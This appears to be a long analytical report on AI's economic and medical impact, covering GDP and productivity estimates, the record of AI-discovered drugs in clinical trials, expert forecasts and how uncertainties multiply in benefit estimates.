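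The proofs therefore do not show when cures will arrive. They are also weak evidence that AI will be bad at medicine, since a model that can reason through a long proof may also reason better about cells, and nobody has measured how far such skills carry over. Even a perfect checker can only check the problem as people have stated it. Lean checks that a proof follows from its definitions, but mathematicians have to check that the definitions mean what they should. The equivalent step for a drug is choosing the right target in the body, and researchers often choose the wrong one.

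### The national figures

So far, AI has affected the US economy mainly through spending on data centres. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, estimates that this has raised GDP by about 0.3 percent. Furman, an economist, used the Federal Reserve's main model of the economy to compare the actual boom with a world in which such investment had stayed on its earlier trend. By the third quarter of 2026, spending was above that trend by 1.3 percent of GDP. But about three-quarters of it went on imports, which add nothing to US output:

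1.3% × 0.25 ≈ 0.3%.

Share prices also rose, and people who feel richer spend more. Including the stock market boom brings the effect to about 0.6 percent. In Furman's simulation, if both booms ended, growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the following year.

These figures measure the demand from building AI and would be much the same if the data centres turned out to be useless. Gains from using AI should appear in productivity. Brynjolfsson estimated in early 2026 that US output per hour had grown by about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly twice the average of the previous decade, and attributed this partly to AI. Furman thinks AI has begun to raise productivity but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

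Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) are also cautious. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, they conclude that AI's effect on productivity appears small so far, and that the recent pickup in productivity probably reflects causes that predate generative AI. They still think AI will likely have large and lasting effects eventually. They completed most of their analysis in June 2026.

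Consumers' gains look larger. According to the latest survey estimate, Americans get $183 billion a year in value from chatbots beyond what they pay, or about 0.5 percent of GDP. That is close to Furman's 0.6 percent, but most of it is not counted in GDP. Sceptics have underrated such gains before, with the internet. Smith (2026) recalls in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans* that the economist Paul Krugman predicted in 1998 that the internet's economic impact would be no greater than the fax machine's. Later studies found that online shopping and fast connections brought households large benefits.

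### Why large gains on tasks become small national ones

A worker can save 40 percent of the time on a task while the country saves almost nothing. Suppose the task takes up 10 percent of all working hours and AI is used for 30 percent of that work:

0.40 × 0.10 × 0.30 = 1.2 percent of working hours.

If workers spend a quarter of the saved time checking what the AI produced, the saving falls to 0.9 percent. Spread over three years, that would add 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth, which is hard to distinguish from normal variation. These numbers are invented, but Carollo and colleagues find that most firms do use AI only lightly or not at all, though use is growing rapidly.

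Checking can also limit the gains of firms that do use AI. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed 300 million work events, including code changes and calendar entries, from 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Programmers became more productive, but the firms' software output did not rise by as much. With AI agents, reviews of new code took longer, and reviewers left more comments and sent back a larger share of the changes. If programmers write 50 percent more code but reviewers can handle only 10 percent more, the firm can release only 10 percent more. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports on a study with the same pattern, in which developers wrote much more code with AI but their releases of new software did not increase as much.

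Firms can move programmers into reviewing, automate some of the checks, or change what they build. Such reorganisation takes time, as it did with electricity, but it should gradually shrink this part of the gap. The part that comes from free services may persist, since GDP leaves out most of what their users gain.

### Old studies and new models

These studies all measure particular systems on selected tasks, and the systems change quickly. In METR's first trial, developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. In March 2025, the best models could complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a harder set of tasks by November 2026. They estimate that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. At that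 rate, by the time a six-month study is finished, new models can handle tasks about three times as long as the models it tested could. The 19 percent slowdown was a sound measurement of early 2025, but it does not limit what developers could gain from AI now.

A test score can understate a model's ability. *Evaluations and Measurement* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 percent on ARC, a set of puzzles, when the testing software discarded the model's private reasoning after each move and eventually discarded its older moves too. When the reasoning was kept and the older material was condensed instead of deleted, the same model scored 38.3 percent.

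Future gains could also be smaller than past ones. Noy and Zhang's 40 percent time saving came from short writing tasks, and a much better model could still save less time on work that depends on years of knowledge about one company. The university trial shows that giving people a capable tool can leave them worse off. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on actual tasks from Epoch's staff. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on its index of AI capabilities.

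## The record of AI-discovered drugs in human trials

Clinical trials are the test of AI's work in medicine, and companies have been running them on drugs found with the help of AI since about 2015. Some of those drugs have failed, one has reached the market in China, and another is close to reaching the market in the US.

### What each phase tests

A drug normally goes through three phases of trials before a regulator decides whether to approve it. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* summarises the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) figures for the usual size and length of these phases.

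- Phase I lasts several months and involves 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers. Doctors look for a safe dose and measure how the body absorbs and clears the drug.
- Phase II lasts from several months to two years and involves up to several hundred patients. It gives the first good indication of whether the drug works.
- Phase III lasts one to four years and involves 300 to 3,000 patients. It compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment, and can reveal less common side effects.

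*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* explains that phase I trials mainly test the molecule, while phase II trials test the theory of the disease that the drug is based on. Most drugs act on a particular protein, called the target, and a drug aimed at the wrong target will usually fail in phase II.

### The dispute over the label

AI can help choose a drug's target, design the molecule or predict how it will behave in the body. Nobody has settled how much of this work AI must do before a drug counts as "AI-discovered". In Human Progress' *how ai uncovers new ways to tackle difficult diseases*, the Oxford professor Charlotte Deane points out that people have done much of the work in every example so far. The FDA doesn't record whether a company used AI to discover a drug, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), so any total depends on which drugs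 the person counting chooses to include.

Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill owned by the Japanese company Takeda, is the most advanced of the disputed cases. The American startup Nimbus Therapeutics discovered it by assessing more than 13,000 compounds with physics simulations and machine learning. The simulations use the forces between atoms to calculate how tightly a molecule will bind to a protein, while machine learning predicts a molecule's properties from examples. Nimbus's head of research, Peter Tummino, would not call it the "first AI-approved drug", because the compound dates from 2020. But Takeda's programme lead told Dermatology Times, in *AI-Driven Chemistry*, that the drug binds as strongly as expected from its "AI design features".

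In two phase III trials, 69 to 71 percent of patients on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13 percent on placebo. The drug has also outperformed two approved pills, Otezla and Sotyktu, as Gardner (2026) reports in *Takeda’s $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in head-to-head test*. In the trial against Sotyktu, 35 percent of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 14 percent on Sotyktu. The FDA should decide on the drug in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

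These results show how much a better molecule can achieve against a known target, but not that AI can find new biology. Sotyktu blocks the same enzyme as zasocitinib, TYK2, and the FDA approved it for psoriasis in 2022, so researchers already knew that the target worked. BioPharma Dive reports that Nimbus had long argued its molecule was more selective than others, so patients could safely take higher doses. If that is why zasocitinib did better, good molecular design can make a drug more effective as well as safer.

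### An approval in China

As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed. But China's regulator had conditionally approved Mprosevir, a COVID-19 pill that scientists at Westlake University in Hangzhou developed with AI. *China aprueba la comercialización del primer fármaco innovador asistido por IA* (People's Daily, 2026) reported the approval on 3 September.

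The search began with a DNA-encoded library, a mixture of 49 billion compounds, each with its own DNA tag. Scientists put the target protein into the mixture, pull it out again, and read the tags to identify the compounds that stuck to it. Many of these compounds are false leads, because a compound may stick to the wrong part of the protein or to almost any protein. The search produced more than 100 candidates. An AI model narrowed them to nine within days, and six of the nine strongly inhibited the target in laboratory tests.

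AI therefore saved the team from making and testing about 90 compounds, but the library had already excluded most possible compounds. The target was also well known. It is an enzyme the coronavirus needs to copy itself, and more than 100 projects worldwide were working on it by the end of 2025, according to 潮新闻's *西湖大学自主研发，国内首款AI辅助创新药获批上市* (2026). The team spent another two years trying to improve the molecule, using AI predictions to guide each round of experiments, but concluded that the original was the best.

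Westlake says the drug took three and a half years to go from discovery to the end of clinical trials, but the team formed in March 2020, about six and a half years before the approval. In an interview in 刘 (2026), *我国首款AI辅助创新药获批上市*, Huang Jing, one of the team's scientists, says that AI has cut costs but has not yet transformed drug development as a whole, because companies often use it for only one early step.

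### Success rates so far

The first systematic count was *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), by Jayatunga and colleagues at the Boston Consulting Group. They examined drugs from companies built around AI and found success rates of 80 to 90 percent in phase I and about 40 percent in phase II. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* gives the underlying numbers. Of 75 compounds that had entered trials since 2015, 24 had finished phase I, and 21 of those succeeded. Ten had finished phase II, and four of those succeeded. The 75 included vaccines, as well as existing drugs for which AI had suggested a new use.

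The phase I result is unlikely to be luck. Historical estimates of the whole industry's phase I success rate range from 40 to 65 percent. Even at 65 percent, 21 or more of 24 drugs would succeed only about once in 75 tries.

The 40 percent success rate in phase II could easily be luck. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* compares it with an industry average of 29 percent, which makes AI look better, but other reviews put the historical average at about 40 percent. With only ten drugs, the choice of benchmark hardly matters, because the result is compatible with both no improvement and a doubling of the success rate. If each drug had a 29 percent chance of success, four or more of the ten would succeed about one time in three. If AI had doubled that chance to 58 percent, four or fewer would succeed about one time in five.

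More recently, the IQVIA Institute, the research arm of a company that runs clinical trials, compared small drug companies' programmes that used AI with those that did not. Over the latest three years, 75 percent of the AI programmes succeeded in phase I, a much higher rate than for the others, according to Roland (2026) in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*. The two groups did about equally well in phase II, and too few drugs had finished phase III to compare. Roland calls the AI group "relatively small" but doesn't give its size, so readers can't calculate how much of the phase I difference might be due to chance.

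Roland argues that the phase II result is still encouraging. If AI were merely getting weak drugs through phase I, more of them would fail in phase II, and that hasn't happened. But AI has not yet visibly improved the industry as a whole. Overall success rates did not change in 2025, and the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) finds that the gaps between trials grew by three months.

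### What better odds would add

A drug reaches patients only if it passes every phase, so its overall chance of success is the product of the separate chances. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, a US trade group, calculated rates for 2011 to 2020 of about 52 percent in phase I, 29 percent in phase II, 58 percent in phase III and 91 percent at the approval stage:

0.52 × 0.29 × 0.58 × 0.91 = 0.08, or 8 percent.

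The IQVIA Institute's *Global Biopharma R&D Boasts Increased Funding, Productivity and Product Launches in 2023* used a different calculation and reported 10.8 percent for 2023, the highest since 2018. The table shows how the 8 percent would change if AI improved only the first two phases.

| Case | Phase I | Phase II | Overall success | Drugs tested per approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry, 2011–2020 | 52% | 29% | 8% | 12.6 |
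| Phase I at about BCG's rate | 85% | 29% | 13% | 7.7 |
| Both phases at about BCG's rates | 85% | 40% | 18% | 5.6 |
| Phase I at about BCG's rate, phase II doubled | 85% | 58% | 26% | 3.8 |

Phase II matters most because it eliminates the largest share of drugs. Overall success would rise to 27 percent if every drug passed phase II, but only to 15 percent if every drug passed phase I instead.

If only the phase I success rate improves, more drugs get approved, but more patients also spend months taking drugs that don't work. At the industry's success rates, 52 of every 100 drugs entering trials reach phase II, and 37 of those fail there. If 85 reached phase II and the success rate there stayed the same, 60 would fail.

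Even the last row is well short of the tenfold acceleration in Amodei's forecast. An increase from 8 to 26 percent would give 3.3 times as many approvals from the same number of drugs. To get ten times as many, companies would also have to put about three times as many drugs into trials. AI could design the extra molecules, but companies would still need to find the patients and pay for the trials.

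### When AI chooses the target

Rentosertib is the best test so far of whether AI can find new biology. It is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and often kills within a few years of diagnosis. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI to pick the target, a protein called TNIK, and then to generate a molecule that blocks it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that the work up to choosing a candidate for further development took about 18 months. One of the lead investigators says nobody had linked TNIK to fibrosis before.

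After a phase I trial in 78 healthy people, Insilico ran a phase IIa trial, a small early version of phase II. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* reports that Insilico randomly assigned 71 patients to one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks, while they continued their usual medicines. The trial mainly tested safety, and most patients tolerated the drug well, though a few had liver problems, diarrhoea or low potassium.

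Doctors follow the disease by measuring how much air a patient can breathe out after a full breath. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that this volume rose by 98.4 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres on placebo. Blood levels of proteins linked to scarring fell with treatment. *Redefining drug discovery* adds that higher doses had larger effects, which would be less likely if the improvement were only chance.

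Still, each group had only about 18 patients. If changes in lung capacity vary between patients with a standard deviation of 200 millilitres, the difference of 119 millilitres is about 0.6 standard deviations. By the 16/d² rule for trial sizes, a trial would need about 45 patients per group to detect that difference reliably. A 12-week gain also doesn't show that patients will live longer.

The phase III trial should be much more informative. It will compare the drug with a placebo for a year in about 320 patients at 47 Chinese hospitals and clinics. If half the patients get the drug and half get the placebo, the trial could detect a difference of about 63 millilitres under the same assumption. The first patient received a dose in September 2026, and Insilico expects the main results in October 2029.

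Other drugs that depended on AI's understanding of a disease have done worse. BenevolentAI used AI to identify the targets of BEN-2293, an ointment for eczema. The ointment was safe in a phase IIa trial but did not relieve itching or inflammation better than a placebo. *AI in Drug Discovery* reports that the company later cut jobs. It also reports limited effects for Recursion Pharmaceuticals' REC-994, a drug meant to treat malformed blood vessels in the brain. Patients' early scans looked promising, but longer follow-up did not confirm the improvement, which is one reason to be cautious about rentosertib's 12-week results. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that Verge Genomics used AI to identify VRG50635 as a treatment for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, but the drug never got past an early trial.

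Drugs for known targets can fail too. The British company Exscientia and Japan's Sumitomo used AI to design DSP-1181, a drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder that acts on a serotonin receptor psychiatrists had studied for decades. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* notes that they dropped it after phase I even though it seemed safe, and that companies often stop drugs for commercial reasons as well as medical ones. Whether DSP-1181 counts as a phase I success therefore depends on whether "success" means that a drug was safe or that its developer took it further. Exscientia also stopped a cancer programme when a competitor's results suggested that drugs for the same target had little effect, a problem that a better molecule would not have solved.

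### Why the easy targets matter

Companies that use AI may do well in phase I partly because of the drugs they choose to make. *AI in small-molecule drug discovery*, an earlier BCG study by Jayatunga, Xie and colleagues, found that more than 60 percent of the targets disclosed by AI companies belonged to well-known classes, such as enzymes. The researchers had detailed information for only about a quarter of the programmes, so the true share could be quite different. Roland likewise finds that most AI programmes in IQVIA's group designed a molecule for a target that biologists already knew.

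*Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an argument by Bender and colleagues that most AI programmes combine established biology with chemistry that carries a lower risk of safety problems. Chemists have long experience with established targets and know which kinds of molecule tend to be toxic. Drugs from such programmes would therefore do better than average in phase I even if AI had contributed nothing. IQVIA's comparison matches companies by size, but companies of similar size can still work on targets that differ in difficulty.

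Familiar targets should also help in phase II, since researchers have more reason to expect them to work. If AI companies chose more familiar targets than their peers and still had no higher success rate in phase II, that would be slight evidence against the value of AI. If both groups chose equally familiar targets, their equal success rates would suggest only that AI had not yet improved the choice of targets.

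### A result that would support the larger claims

The forecast that AI will cure most diseases assumes that AI will understand diseases that people do not. The most relevant evidence would therefore be phase II results for drugs that act on targets AI chose, where no one had yet shown that acting on those targets works in patients. Independent researchers could list these drugs before their trials begin, so that companies couldn't leave out the failures. They could then compare the results with those of other drugs for equally new targets in the same diseases.

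Even a small number of drugs could be enough to detect a large improvement. Suppose that 20 AI-discovered drugs finish phase II. Ten or more would succeed less than 5 percent of the time if each had the usual 29 percent chance of success, but more than 80 percent of the time if AI had doubled that chance to 58 percent. The usual rate is probably lower for drugs with new targets, so even fewer successes among them would be impressive. Detecting a smaller improvement would take far more drugs.

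The size of the effects would also matter. Amodei's argument that trials can become short depends on drugs that work far better than today's, but a drug can pass phase II with only a modest benefit. Several large effects in diseases with poor animal models, such as Alzheimer's, would support his argument more than many slightly better drugs for psoriasis. Phase III trials would then have to confirm those effects, because small trials with striking results often exaggerate the benefit.

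### Old tools in new trials

Nearly all the results so far come from AI that is several years old. Nimbus identified zasocitinib in 2020, and IntuitionLabs traces the modelling behind it to about 2016. The Westlake team chose its molecule only six months after first producing the target protein. Most of the compounds in BCG's count came from specialised programs that predict or generate molecules, not from systems that can plan experiments and work on a problem for hours.

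The record is therefore weak evidence about what current models can do, and even weaker evidence about the AI that Amodei describes. The high phase I success rates also do not show that current models capture the biology of disease better than the older programs did, because phase I barely tests that.

Better evidence will take years. If a company designs a drug with a current model in December 2026 and spends one year on animal tests, six months on phase I and two years on phase II, it will have the phase II result in mid-2030. By then, the model that designed the drug will be more than three years old.

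## Surveys, forecasts and their track record

Until drugs designed with today's AI have been through trials, any estimate has to rely partly on judgement. Several groups have asked AI researchers, economists and trained forecasters for their judgements.

### What AI researchers expect

In October 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues ran the largest survey of AI researchers, with answers from 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals. They reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which a journal published in 2025. They asked respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divided 100 percent among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad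 (e.g. human extinction)".

About 68 percent of the AI researchers surveyed thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of the optimists still gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome, and 59 percent of the pessimists gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely good one. Across all respondents, the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5 percent and the mean was 9 percent. One in ten put it at 25 percent or more. It is accurate to report both that most AI researchers are optimistic and that over a third of them see at least a 10 percent chance of disaster.

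These answers don't measure how large the benefits would be, since "extremely good" has no unit. Grace and colleagues came closer by asking about the argument that AI doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. The median respondent gave about an even chance that this argument is broadly correct. But the median estimate for the chance of explosive progress within two years of high-level machine intelligence was only 20 percent, rising to 80 percent within 30 years. Amodei's "compressed 21st century" needs roughly a tenfold acceleration, so the typical researcher in 2023 considered it possible but expected it to take longer.

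### Forecasts of growth and health

Economists expect much less. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 "superforecasters" and 401 members of the public. Superforecasters are people who ranked among the most accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly about world politics. The survey took about eight hours to complete.

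Respondents considered three scenarios for 2030, with slow, moderate or rapid AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and can do years of research in months or even days. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39 percent chance, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent. The table shows the median forecasts of yearly US growth in the late 2040s.

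| Group | Overall forecast | If AI progress is rapid | Typical 10th to 90th percentile, rapid case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

The economists' medians imply that US GDP in 2050 would be about 25 percent larger in the rapid scenario than in their overall forecast. Growth is far faster in models where machines do all the work, at 20 to 30 percent a year. The survey described what AI could do, and respondents judged how much of it people would use. Economists expected slow adoption, as with electricity, as well as an ageing population and shortages of energy and chips.

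The last column shows how unsure a typical respondent was, not how much respondents disagreed. When Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' answers, the 90th percentile for growth in the rapid case rose to 8.4 percent. AI experts also disagreed about how likely the scenarios were, and the middle half of them gave the slow one a probability between 17 and 60 percent. Experts' disagreement about the long-run economy came mostly from different views of how very capable AI would affect it, and less from different views of how soon such AI would arrive, so better AI would not settle the disagreement by itself.

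The best source on health is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, which reports forecasts from June and July 2026 by a panel of more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters. The median expert expects US life expectancy to rise from 79 years to 85 by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and to 95 if it is rapid. As a rule, halving death rates adds about eight years, so the slow case requires death rates about 40 percent lower at every age and the rapid case about 75 percent lower. Even the rapid forecast is well below the 150-year lifespan Amodei suggests, and it allows more than 70 years to get there.

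Tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. The median expert expects 1.65 million deaths from them in 2050 with slow AI progress and 500,000 with rapid progress. Many panellists doubted that new treatments would soon make much difference, because poverty and weak health systems keep these deaths high. Others thought AI might help by reducing poverty. The gap of 1.15 million deaths a year is not purely an effect of AI, since a world with rapid AI progress would probably differ in other ways too.

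The panel also expects the gains to be uneven. With rapid progress, the median forecast for growth in 2050 is 5 percent in advanced economies, more than double the recent rate. In developing economies it stays close to 6 percent, about what they averaged in the 2000s. Some panellists feared that robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries and close off the usual route out of poverty. Most panellists expected little change in life satisfaction. The world average was 5.44 out of 10 in 2025, and no group's median forecast for any scenario exceeds 6.1.

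Forecasts for AI-discovered drugs vary more between groups. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert expected these drugs to account for 5 percent of sales of recently approved US drugs by 2030 and 25 percent by 2040. Superforecasters expected 45 percent by 2040, and the public expected 15 percent. A larger share of sales would not necessarily mean better drugs, because AI could become a standard tool without improving the results.

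The public is less hopeful than the experts. Among US adults, 16 percent expect AI to have a positive impact on society and 40 percent a negative one, according to Good Faith Media's *U.S. Adults Have Mixed Views of AI, Pew Study Finds* (2026). For their own lives, 23 percent expect a positive impact and 31 percent a negative one. The Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in late June and found that 52 percent were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37 percent in 2021. Only 9 percent were more excited than concerned.

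### Cures that came late

Past promises about medicine are a reason to doubt forecasts with early dates. Before the National Cancer Act of 1971 expanded US cancer research, campaigners were calling for a cure by 1976, the country's 200th birthday. The age-adjusted cancer death rate instead kept rising until 1991, and has since fallen by about a third, partly because fewer people smoke. In 2003, the head of the National Cancer Institute set a goal of ending suffering and death from cancer by 2015.

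The Human Genome Project met its technical goals early but took much longer to help patients. Its scientists finished in 2003, two years ahead of schedule, and the cost of reading one person's genome later fell from about $100 million to under $1,000. When they announced a first draft in 2000, President Clinton said it would revolutionise the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of most, if not all, human diseases. Francis Collins, who led the public project, expected doctors to be able to diagnose genetic risks within ten years. In 2010, however, researchers who had followed 19,000 women for 12 years found that 101 genetic variants linked to heart disease did not help predict who would get it. Some treatments eventually followed, including the first approved gene-editing therapy, which arrived in 2023 for sickle cell disease and depends on a discovery that scientists made by comparing many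 people's genomes.

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. In 2025, US training programmes offered a record number of radiology places. AI had become good at particular tasks, such as finding signs of pneumonia on a chest X-ray. But radiologists also decide which scans a patient needs and discuss the results with other doctors, and hospitals kept ordering more scans. Hinton has since said he spoke too broadly and meant only the reading of images.

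### AI that came early

Forecasts of what AI can do have often been wrong in the other direction. In 2023, researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues expected it to take 27 years before AI had an even chance of being able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, less than three years after the survey, and Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis two months later.

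A year before the first of these proofs, forecasters still thought a solution this soon was unlikely. In August and September 2025, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 10 percent chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2027, and a 20 percent chance by 2030. A quarter of the experts put the chance by 2030 at 50 percent or more, and another quarter put it at 10 percent or less.

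Some of those low forecasts may still score well, even if the forecasters who made them badly underestimated AI. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster interviewed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, gave only 2 percent for 2027 but 40 percent for 2030. He had noticed that the Clay Institute recognises a solution only after it has been published for at least two years. A proof published in autumn 2026 can't qualify before late 2028, which is too late for the 2027 question.

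An earlier tournament, in 2022, had 169 participants, and 38 of its questions had answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants underestimated AI's scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Superforecasters were about as accurate as the subject experts across all the questions, but they underestimated these scores the most, so their good record on world politics evidently did not carry over to AI.

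People who expect fast AI progress have predicted test scores more accurately than AI's effects on the world. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines predictions by 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for the best score on a set of very hard mathematics problems was 40 percent, and the best model reached 40.7 percent. But they expected the combined yearly revenue of three leading AI companies to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, and it reached $30.4 billion. They also expected 2 percent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6 percent did. The revenue figure is an exception to the idea that AI's effects always lag behind its abilities, though revenue doesn't measure whether customers' lives improve.

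### Why the errors point in opposite directions

A forecaster can be too pessimistic about when AI will master a skill and too optimistic about when people will benefit from it, because these are separate steps. Suppose someone expects AI to master a skill in 10 years and patients to benefit 5 years after that, in year 15. If AI masters the skill in 4 years but patients benefit only 20 years later, in year 24, the forecaster was 6 years too pessimistic about the skill and 9 years too optimistic about the benefit.

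AI developers can speed up the first step by adding computing power and testing new models within hours. The later steps involve trials, regulators, hospitals and patients, and each can hold up the rest. People impressed by a new ability may forget these later steps, and people who have seen the delays may not notice how fast the ability is improving.

The comparison is not entirely fair, however, because the medical predictions above came mostly from people who were campaigning for research or celebrating it, whereas most of the AI forecasts came from surveys whose respondents weren't promoting anything. Writers also remember spectacular failures better than modest predictions that came true. Medicine has sometimes beaten expectations. In early 2020, many experts thought that even 12 to 18 months was optimistic for a COVID-19 vaccine, but the first ones arrived within a year. AI researchers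 have also been far too optimistic. In 1965, Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

The record still gives some reason to move forecasts earlier for work that a computer can check, and later for benefits that depend on long trials or on delivery in poor countries. Moving those forecasts later would be wrong if AI also shortened the trials or the delivery, for example by predicting trial results. Neither genome sequencing nor the image-reading programs of 2016 could do that, so their history doesn't rule it out.

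### What surveys can and cannot show

Surveys are good evidence of what a group believes and how much its members disagree. They are weaker evidence about the future, partly because small changes in wording can alter the answers greatly. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every occupation. The first group put an even chance at 2047 and the second at 2116, although the two events are nearly the same. The answers also depended on the format of the question. For tasks, an even chance was 17 years away when respondents named a year for a given probability, and 34 years away when they named a probability for a given year.

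Survey results also depend on who answers. Before a public event at Harvard about the dangers of AI, the audience put the probability of extinction or a similar disaster at about 50 percent on average, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). AI researchers averaged 16 percent on a similar question in 2023. Only 15 percent of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted took part, although checks for bias found no large effect. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, and about 3 percent finished the survey. Weighting the economists' answers by experience and region changed the results little, but weighting can't correct for people who took part because they already had strong views about AI. Most AI researchers are also not experts in medicine or economics, which determine much of the benefit.

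Averaging many forecasts cancels individual mistakes but not shared ones. Experts read the same papers and hear the same announcements, so they can all be wrong together. If ρ is the correlation between any two people's errors, the typical error of an average of n forecasts, relative to one person's, is

√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

If 300 forecasters made independent errors, the typical error of their average forecast would be 6 percent of one forecaster's. If their errors had a correlation of 0.25, it would be 50 percent, and adding thousands more forecasters would hardly reduce it.

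Forecasters have no track record on unprecedented events such as the arrival of machines that surpass people at most work. Superforecasters proved their skill on questions that were answered within months or a few years. The institute can test its panel's shorter forecasts, but it can score those that assume rapid progress only if rapid progress happens by 2030. Economists gave that a 14 percent chance, and if they are right, the forecasts that matter most for estimating the benefits of advanced AI will probably never be scored.

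## Why the upper end of the estimates is hard to bound

The highest forecasts are hard to rule out if nobody can score the forecasts that matter most. Projections from growth models range from almost no change to growth of 30 percent a year or more, and estimates of how long people could live run up to 1,400 years. An upper bound would help because even a small chance of an enormous benefit can outweigh everything else in an expected value calculation.

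### Where the uncertainty comes from

Nobody knows how capable AI will become. Evidence on this arrives quickly, but it covers only models that already exist.

Nobody knows how much advanced AI could achieve within the laws of nature, either. Biologists have found no law that fixes a maximum human lifespan, but no experiment has shown that a body could repair itself indefinitely. Physics does set some limits, such as the amount of energy a star gives off, but they are too high to narrow the range much.

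The uncertainty about the speed of adoption is more limited, because adoption can't exceed 100 percent. If adoption is slow, people alive today will benefit less, though the same benefits may still be possible eventually.

People also disagree about what is good, and no experiment could settle that disagreement. Two people could agree on every fact about a future and still value it differently by a factor of billions, because only one of them counts people who might never exist.

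### How uncertainties multiply

An estimate of the health benefits might multiply five quantities:

benefit = useful discoveries × share that work in patients × people reached × years gained by each × value of a year.

Suppose the best guess for each is uncertain by a factor of 3. This means there is about a two-in-three chance that the true value lies between a third of the guess and three times the guess. Suppose also that the errors are independent and that the logarithm of each quantity follows a bell curve, which makes the quantity itself log-normal. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the standard deviation of the product's logarithm is

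σ = √5 × ln 3 = 2.46.

The 90 percent interval extends 1.645 standard deviations each way, which is a factor of e^(1.645 × 2.46), or about 57. If the median estimate is 100 million years of life, the interval runs from under 2 million to 5.7 billion.

The mean is much higher than the median:

mean / median = e^(σ²/2) = 20.

An outcome 57 times the median adds 56 times the median to the total, while an outcome one fifty-seventh of the median subtracts less than the median itself. The ratio is also very sensitive to how uncertain each factor is.

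| Uncertainty in each factor | 90% interval, each way | Mean divided by median |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 13-fold | 3.3 |
| Factor of 3 | 57-fold | 20 |
| Factor of 4 | 164-fold | 122 |

Errors that tend to go in the same direction widen the range further. For example, better AI might produce more discoveries, and those discoveries might also be more likely to work. With a correlation of 0.2 between the errors, the mean in the middle row rises from 20 to about 230 times the median. But two of the five quantities have natural limits, since a share can't exceed 100 percent and AI can't treat more people than exist. Someone making a careful estimate would cut off the log-normal curve at those limits, which would lower the mean.

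### When the mean and the median give different advice

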